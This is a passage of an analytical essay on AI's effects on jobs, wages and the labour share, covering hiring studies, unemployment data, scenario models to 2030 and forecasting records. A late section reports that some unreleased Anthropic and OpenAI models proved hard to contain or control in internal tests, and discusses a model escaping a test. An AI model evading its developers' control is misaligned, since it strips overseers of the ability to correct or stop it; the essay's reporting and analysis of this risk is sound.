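A better test would compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, but this is difficult because firms choose whether to adopt it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, addressed this problem using the contracts of GitHub, a Microsoft company that stores and manages other firms' software code. In January 2023 GitHub started selling businesses an AI coding assistant called Copilot. Customers found it easiest to buy at their regular contract review, when their lawyers and security staff were meeting anyway. They had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so whether a firm faced the decision early or late was close to random.

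A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and it was hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers. From these differences, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29 per cent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, at firms that bought it because of when they were reviewed. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent. Firms hired as many experienced engineers as before, but the people they hired had more experience and more advanced degrees. Neither departures nor the total number of technical staff changed noticeably in the first year. Hiring of accountants didn't change either, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze.

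This is the best evidence so far that AI itself reduces the hiring of beginners. It covers 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 per cent of American programmers, but only one kind of work and one product. The data end in June 2025, and newer systems have since overtaken the product. People these firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. Dillon works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the product, though it isn't obvious which result would suit the company.

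Raymond and Dillon also help to explain why other studies conflict. Even at firms that never bought Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 per cent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. They attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to wider forces like those behind this fall, so studies that compare occupations may overstate how much AI reduced hiring. Studies that compare adopters with other firms can understate it, because adopters were already hiring more before they had the tool. That may be why European firms that used AI heavily were about 4 per cent more likely to take on staff, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026).

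In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries to compare foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of companies that had not. Juniors became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters' branches, mainly because senior employment grew. For example, a branch with 40 juniors and 60 senior staff that hires 10 more seniors reduces its junior share from 40 to 36 per cent without cutting any jobs. They also found signs of modest growth in total employment, so a falling junior share doesn't by itself show that juniors have lost jobs to AI.

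AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, might have larger effects than a coding assistant. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) starts with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models. In these data, agents' share of the text that the models processed rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later. Borri and colleagues classed a company as more exposed to agents if its share price moved more closely with weekly growth in agent use, then counted the job advertisements of 1,784 listed American companies.

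They found no difference in the growth of job advertisements between more and less exposed companies before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable agent, in September 2025. Over the next six months, advertisements grew 4.7 per cent less at a company one standard deviation more exposed than average. The difference was in non-senior jobs, and the estimate for senior jobs was too small to be statistically significant. This evidence is indirect, because share prices respond to many things and advertisements don't directly measure employment. But it covers a period after Raymond and Dillon's data end, and it also suggests that the effect falls on beginners.

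A fall in job advertisements might only mean that managers expect AI to do the work. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) warns that firms may change their hiring plans before they have installed anything. If so, some of the jobs could come back if the AI does worse than expected. Raymond and Dillon's result is harder to explain this way, because they could see which firms had bought the tool.

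### Unemployment

Unemployment figures look much less worrying. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree. They focused on June, July and August 2026, because new graduates look for work in those months and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

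They compared that summer with earlier ones, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Neither comparison showed a significant rise in unemployment. They also counted people who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently. This made the unemployment rate nearly two points higher, but the comparisons still showed no significant rise. Among graduates, unemployment did seem to be related to whether an occupation suits remote work.

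A finding of "no significant rise" does not rule out a modest one, because the survey includes few people in this exact group each month. EPI, an American think tank close to the labour movement, reports in *Class of 2026* that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, so trouble among the rest would barely change the average. EPI doubts that AI is to blame for the weak job market, since unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees.

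Anthropic found that the gap in unemployment between the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and those with no exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. However, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started work in exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022. That result only just reached statistical significance, and there was no such fall among older workers. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said newer data showed the same pattern, Lichtenberg reports. Although Anthropic might prefer the public to think that its product puts nobody out of work, its chief executive has repeatedly warned of heavy job losses, so its economists were not simply repeating his message.

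The Yale Budget Lab, a research group, also found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment in its analysis of 14 October 2026. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

By contrast, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. Its results may differ from Anthropic's partly because Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do, while Anthropic ranks them by what people use Claude for.

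Even if Kaymak is right, AI explains only part of the weaker job market. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Aggregate or Structural* that unemployed people's chance of finding a job had fallen most for those with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But people in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the total fall since mid-2023. The paper calls AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor".

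### Europe

Several European studies have found the American pattern in a weaker form. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, compared occupations in France by how easily AI could do or assist their tasks. It found that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations where AI could do most. Contract terminations had also fallen, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms.

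This is not because French firms have ignored the technology. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 companies and found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, though mainly in support functions.

Germany's ifo Institute has built an early indicator that compares employment by age and exposure to AI. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that fewer people are starting careers in highly exposed occupations, while total employment is stable. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, sees "no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI". A British study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

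Finland is an exception, according to *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*. The French and German results also compare occupations, so they face the same objections about education, interest rates and remote work as the American ones. Agreement between countries makes it less likely that the pattern merely reflects which firms are ADP's clients, but it doesn't rule out causes that all of these countries share.

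### How young workers can fall behind while employment rises

Most of these findings can be true together. Suppose a country has 2 million workers, and that its young workers follow the ADP percentages:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, in exposed jobs | 100,000 | 89,000 | −11% |
| Young, in other jobs | 100,000 | 110,000 | +10% |
| Everyone else | 1,800,000 | 1,926,000 | +7% |
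| Total | 2,000,000 | 2,125,000 | +6% |

The number of young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by 11,000. Compared with other young workers, this group is 19 per cent behind, a shortfall of 21,000 jobs, or about 1 per cent of all jobs in the country. Total employment has nevertheless risen by 125,000 to a record high.

The comparison can also exaggerate the harm. If a graduate who can't get a programming job becomes a care worker, exposed jobs lose one person and the comparison group gains one. Suppose 5,000 of the young people in other jobs had made that switch. If they hadn't, there would have been 94,000 young people in exposed jobs and 105,000 in other jobs, a gap of about 10 per cent instead of 19. Those 5,000 people are employed, though perhaps in work they didn't want.

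Slower hiring also raises the unemployment rate less than dismissals do, because workers who lose their jobs usually look for new ones and count as unemployed, while a student who would have been hired may stay at university, take different work, or stop looking. The Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer of them moved straight from outside the workforce into a job, not because of layoffs. In Anthropic's survey data, many new entrants have no previous occupation, so economists can't count them as unemployed programmers.

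Kaymak's findings still conflict with studies that find no difference in unemployment, though more data may resolve this. Otherwise, the evidence is consistent with modest harm, mostly to one group. This is enough to refute the claim that nobody has lost an opportunity because of AI, but it doesn't support In These Times' description of the industry as already a disaster for workers, at least in terms of the number of jobs.

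### Call centres and freelance writing

In a few occupations, total employment or demand has fallen. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforces, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The firm found that the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on from call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

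Chatbots are a plausible cause, since customer service ranks second, after programming, in Anthropic's list of exposed occupations. But the figures show only that the two things happened together. They include no comparison group, and companies have other ways to reduce calls, such as better websites. Even a small fall in employment can matter, because a worker who moves to a lower-paid job may earn less for years, as the displaced workers in Pennsylvania did.

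Freelancers felt an effect sooner than employees, because clients can cut back on freelance work without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent, so some freelancers gained from the same technology.

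### Pay

Little evidence so far supports Nuno Teles's prediction that employers would use AI to hold down wages. In the ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found few differences in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, those in more exposed jobs got slightly smaller pay rises, whatever their age. The ADP records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could miss some cuts. Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised wages.

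Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on how people use Claude, and found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations dropped by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no effect on employment. The drop was largest among service workers and the lowest paid. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. This would be a large effect, but the evidence is weaker than the payroll records. The study comes from Apollo, an investment company, and its comparison can't distinguish the effect of AI from anything else that slowed pay in those occupations after 2023.

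Wage figures for exposed jobs also leave out people who never got one. A young programmer's salary can hold steady while someone with the same degree earns much less in a shop. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, followed new graduates by the subject they had studied. For those with the most exposed subjects, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors. If AI caused the 13 per cent loss, it is a better measure of what young people have lost than the salaries of those who were hired.

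### The labour share

Some people look for AI's effect in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share was below half.

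Other sources give figures near 53 or 60 per cent for the same country. They are measuring different things:

| Level | What counts as pay | What counts as income |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Employees' pay and benefits | All income in the economy |
| About 53% | The same, plus an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working | Output of businesses other than farms, without government |
| About 60% | Employees' pay and benefits | Income left after replacing worn-out buildings and equipment |

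Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which employees receive $50. The labour share is 50 per cent. If $17 of the income only replaces worn-out equipment, the same $50 is about 60 per cent of the remaining $83. The two percentages differ only because they define income differently, so changes in the labour share are meaningful only within one series.

Even a real fall in the labour share isn't evidence that AI has replaced workers. The American share had been declining since about 2000, long before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. The share also falls whenever profits grow faster than pay. If employees' pay rises from $50 to $51.50 while total income rises from $100 to $104, the share drops from 50 to 49.5 per cent, although workers are paid 3 per cent more.

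AI could cause such a fall without displacing anyone, for example if the companies that sell chips and computing make very large profits. The share could also hold steady while thousands of clerks lose their jobs, if engineers' pay rises enough to offset the clerks' lost wages. A long fall would still matter to the combined view, which is concerned with who holds economic power, but it would not show displacement without evidence about jobs.

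### What broad displacement would look like

If AI began to displace workers in large numbers, employers would dismiss people in exposed jobs more often, instead of only hiring fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already cite research that suggests higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California. The gap in employment would also spread from people in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties, and total employment in the most exposed occupations would fall instead of growing by 4 per cent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the ADP figures regularly, so these changes should show up quickly.

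Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in exposed occupations relative to others. If white-collar workers had a slump as bad as the 2007 to 2009 recession, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers would double from 3 to 6 per cent, a rise well above that threshold. If employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment in that quarter of workers would reach 43 per cent, and national unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 per cent.

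Before blaming AI for such a rise, economists would also want to see it at firms that had adopted AI but not at similar firms still waiting to adopt it. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of a recession that hit offices hardest for the effects of AI. Raymond and Dillon's method could provide this comparison, because software companies sell most new products through contracts with fixed review dates.

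All these comparisons measure exposed workers against unexposed ones, so they would miss harm that reached both groups equally. If laid-off office workers competed for jobs in shops and warehouses, for example, unemployment could rise and pay could fall in those jobs too, and the gap between the two groups would hardly change. Economists would then have to look at simpler figures, such as the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which was close to its highest level in decades in the summer of 2026.

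## How soon AI could replace most workers or become dangerous

Whether AI takes most people's jobs or becomes dangerous depends on how fast its abilities grow and how fast people put them to use, and nobody knows either. The modest harm to young workers so far is consistent with AI's effects staying small, but also with their becoming much larger.

Job loss depends on both AI's abilities and its adoption. An insurer can't replace its claims clerks until software can handle claims and the insurer has bought it, connected it to its records and learned to trust it. Danger may depend mostly on ability, because a system that can break into computer networks or resist its operators could do harm when its developers first run it, before it has any customers. Slow adoption would therefore protect wages more than it would prevent loss of control.

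### A model of the years to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what American jobs, pay and growth would be at the start of 2030 under different assumptions about what AI can do and how much it is used. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They model the economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing one contract, each done by either a person or a machine.

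In mid-2026, by their estimate, about 14 per cent of all work tasks were within AI's reach, and people used AI for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Their three scenarios start from that point and then diverge:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
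| All tasks done with AI (the first row times the second) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

AI's share of tasks would have to double about every nine and a half months to reach 30 per cent in three and a half years, but only every 28 months to match the modest scenario.

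In the model, only cognitive occupations are directly exposed to AI. Korinek and colleagues use this term for management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 per cent of workers. When AI takes over some of their work, employers want fewer of these workers at their current pay. Employers would keep nearly all of them if pay fell at once to its new level, but only half of the gap between current pay and that level closes each year, so employers lay people off in the meantime.

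Those people then look for work, both in their old field, where jobs are disappearing, and in occupations such as construction, where employers are hiring. In normal times, an unemployed person's search outside their own occupational group is only about 17 per cent as effective as a search within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one, partly because so many people would be trying to switch at once. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than other occupations take them on.

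Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives figures that match the substantial scenario. Of every 1,000 workers, 622 have cognitive jobs in 2026. By 2030, AI has displaced 25 of them. Of those 25, 18 have found work in other occupations and 7 are still looking.

These are the main results for 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
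|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

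Even in the extreme scenario, about 88 per cent of the labour force would still have a job in 2030, partly because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

### Who gets the gains in the extreme scenario

Suppose that without AI the economy would produce $100 in 2030, of which workers would get $60 and owners of capital $40. In the extreme scenario, it produces about $132. Workers get 45 per cent of that, which is still about $60. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from $40 to about $72.

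Cognitive workers' total pay falls by about 31 per cent, from $37 to $26, because they have 21.5 per cent fewer jobs, at pay 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, so workers as a group roughly break even. Making up cognitive workers' loss would take a yearly transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers that large in response to a new technology.

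Whether workers break even depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital grows by 3 per cent when the price of renting it rises by 1 per cent. If supply grew by only 1 per cent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 per cent higher instead of 32 per cent, the labour share would be 41 per cent, and workers would get $50 instead of $60. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old price, workers would get about $70. Korinek and colleagues admit that 3 per cent is higher than past saving would suggest, but they chose it because companies can build computing capacity within a year or two, with money from all over the world.

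Slower pay cuts would also harm cognitive workers, but through unemployment. If pay adjusted instantly in the extreme scenario, it would fall by 42 per cent and unemployment would barely rise. If pay barely adjusted, 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

Workers could also lose from much less capable AI. Korinek and colleagues tried a case in which capital is scarce and AI's abilities and use match the substantial scenario, but the assumptions about automation, new tasks and job search come from the extreme scenario. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but workers' income falls from $60 to about $56. Holding cognitive workers' income steady would take 84 per cent of the economy's gains. This case is useful to the near-term view because it doesn't require AI anywhere near superintelligence.

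### Scenarios, not forecasts

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

Anthropic gains if people think AI is powerful, and both the growth and the unemployment in the extreme scenario make it look powerful. The best protection against this bias is that anyone can change the assumptions and see how the results change.

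The division into two groups is also crude. The cognitive group includes healthcare practitioners, so a programmer who retrained as a nurse wouldn't count as having left it, even though Anthropic gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job. In the model, workers who switch groups earn the full pay of their new occupation immediately. The lasting earnings losses of laid-off workers in Pennsylvania suggest that this is too optimistic.

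Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The typical answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 per cent. But people disagreed widely. About 30 per cent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time. The survey shows what the public expects, but the public has no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

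### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), written for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts expert opinion about jobs into three camps.

| Camp | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | New jobs for people | Members include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Too few | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; Anton Korinek |
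| Patient | After more than 10 years | A moderate number | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | They disagree | Many | Marc Andreessen, David Autor |

Amodei thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Matthew Barnett, a start-up co-founder, guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years. That would be the full automation of work that people who hold the combined view fear, and his is one of the few predictions of it that include a date.

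People who expect AI to replace most workers or become dangerous soon and people who expect this to take longer disagree mainly about what AI can do and how quickly it will be adopted, and both sides can cite tests. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals an average of seven hours each. In March 2026, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83 per cent of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take people several days. In the same month, the best system it tested completed only about 4 per cent of them to a professional standard.

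The two results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose an AI gets each hour of work right 95 per cent of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the job. It will finish a seven-hour task 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷) but a 40-hour project only 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). If its reliability rises to 99 per cent an hour, it will finish the 40-hour project 67 per cent of the time. So people who urge patience can be right that AI fails at most real projects, and people who are alarmed can still be right that this may change quickly. The numbers are only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't independent and some can be corrected.

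People excited about AI think it will create more work for people than it removes. If software lets a law firm do a job in half the hours, the firm needs as many lawyers as before only if clients buy twice as much legal work. Tawil doubts that companies would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless. But demand for food was limited, and when farms became more productive, they employed far fewer people.

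The best evidence for the excited case comes from companies that used new machines to make new things. Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 per cent. But those machines couldn't do the new jobs they created, and a sufficiently capable AI might, so the excited case gets weaker the faster AI improves. Some of its supporters acknowledge this. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose team found the shortfall among young American workers, thinks new jobs could outnumber the lost ones, depending on how companies and governments use AI.

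Tawil also points out that the camps could be right at different times. Adoption might be slow for years, until a breakthrough removes the main obstacles and what the alarmed camp fears or the excited camp hopes for suddenly happens. A government that took the slow years as proof that the patient camp was right would then have little time to respond.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow change is "AI as Normal Technology," an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. It predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who expect imminent mass unemployment and people who expect superintelligence to escape control are both too quick to infer what will happen in the world from what AI can do.

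In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI and its effects on society. A laboratory improves a model, somebody builds a product with it, and organisations decide whether to buy the product and then change how they work. People can intervene at each step. They think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so policymakers should worry less about the speed of development and more about deployment.

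Tawil lists several reasons why the later steps take time. Factory owners needed more than 40 years to redesign their buildings around electricity. Companies today keep their data in dozens of incompatible programs, and licensing rules limit what AI may legally do in medicine, law and finance. People also have to check the work of unreliable systems. If a clerk takes ten minutes to process a claim and four to check one that AI has processed, the software saves six minutes. If checking takes nine minutes, the software saves only one, even if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, because the clerk doesn't know which claims it got wrong.

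Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can still be harmful, and they compare AI with cars and social media, whose effects surprised almost everyone. They think social effects are much harder to predict than technical progress, and give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast the state of AI in 2026. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but he was mostly wrong about the direction of its effects on society, as he has conceded.

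This argument is strong on jobs. It explains why employment has barely changed while AI has improved enormously, and a claims department does have to reorganise before it can do without clerks. The weak point is the comparison with electricity, because a company can get new software much faster than it can rebuild a factory.

The argument is less convincing about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the physical world, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. That is true of medical licensing, since an AI can't license itself. But customers, regulators and licensing boards get involved only when a company offers a product. If a company runs a dangerous model on its own computers, most of the steps that are supposed to give people time to react haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor could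 call internal use a form of deployment, but then society would have far fewer opportunities to intervene than they describe.

They also reject "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from present systems to superintelligence, and so see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe. Their advice therefore depends on a forecast of AI's abilities, although they present that advice as a way to avoid relying on such forecasts.

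### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of results with forecasts, including Todd's own and those of superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
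| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests had been well above average. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

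The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

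He also looks back at *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI advances extremely fast. Events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as in the scenario. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take 2.2 to 2.9 years.

Todd has a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Other forecasting records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was 40 per cent on FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7. The median was about 13 percentage points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. People who forecast a year ahead therefore did much better than those who looked further.

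Predictions about what AI can't do have fared badly too. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten things its writer had expected AI to be unable to do that year. The easiest was playing a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May a Claude model finished one Pokémon game after months of play, and in June a newer model finished another game in the series in about 50 hours.

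But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern, and they saw the same one in Kokotajlo's forecasts. The last 18 months don't support concluding from the test results that mass unemployment must also be close.

Use of AI at work has grown a little faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. That is already more than the 4 per cent in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030. The measures differ, because theirs starts from Anthropic's stricter measure of exposure, but the comparison gives some support to the reviewers who found that scenario too modest.

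### AI that helps to build AI

The fastest scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. If this process became strong enough, years of progress could happen within months. Workers and governments would have little time to adapt, and safety researchers would have little time to test each system before the next one arrived.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was not yet building itself there. AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), but the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

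AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research very much. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code and 50 running experiments. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the programming instantly, research would only double in speed. To go faster than that, the company would have to run fewer experiments, choose better ones, or buy more computers.

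Weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's recent advances and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI's help might be important for keeping progress steady without accelerating it. But the October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion that flatters his company. The report covers only one company, though, and steady progress can still be very fast.

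Korinek and colleagues don't model this feedback, which is what the people who most fear a sudden catastrophe are worried about. They build any gains from self-improvement into their assumptions about AI's productivity, and they assume that physical work holds back research in general. As a result, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They say this is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought they might be underestimating the effect.

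### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Mills's report. Some think the problem is fixable. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company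 may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's answer conflicts with the claim that risks arise only at deployment. It also separates the danger of advanced AI from the threat to jobs. A company that keeps a model to itself prevents other employers from using it to replace staff, at least for a while, but the model may still be dangerous. If the company uses it to develop the next model, progress could continue out of public view.

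Outsiders have reasons both to trust and to doubt the report. Its sources have seen the models, and they have some reason to play the danger down, because releasing the models would probably make their companies richer. But "too powerful to release" is also a boast, and it came weeks after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Anonymous employees who talk to a journalist also aren't a random sample of staff, and outsiders can't examine the models themselves.

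The report is reasonable evidence that severe danger is no longer a distant prospect, if severe danger means a system that could do serious damage and that its developers can't reliably control. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could cause human extinction. A model that escapes a test might still depend on computers that people can switch off, and might have neither the ability nor any tendency to go further. Nobody has shown what would make a system dangerous enough to cause extinction. But the belief that dangerous AI is decades away is no longer a good reason to set the problem aside.

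### What could settle the question by 2030

Tawil recommends tracking how well AI does real work, how much companies use it, and whether it assists workers or replaces them. With figures from the scenarios, and with signs of danger added, these results would favour each expectation:

| Expectation | Results by 2030 that would favour it |
|---|---|
| AI replaces office workers quickly | AI does around 30% of all tasks, a fifth of cognitive jobs disappear, and the labour share falls by about 15 percentage points |
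| Adoption is slow | AI's test scores keep rising, but it does around 4% of tasks and the labour share falls by less than 1 point |
| New jobs outnumber lost ones | AI does a large share of tasks, while employment and pay still grow in the occupations that use it most |
| AI becomes dangerous before it replaces most workers | AI research speeds up measurably and developers keep losing control of their systems, while unemployment stays near its usual level |

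The three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, but Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Axios adds that an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs. A recession in 2028, for example, could raise unemployment to the level of the extreme scenario, but it wouldn't raise growth to 15 per cent a year, so economists should look at output and jobs together.

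Disagreement about the danger will be harder to settle, because the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that one was unlikely. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, the chance you give the first expert of being right should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent.

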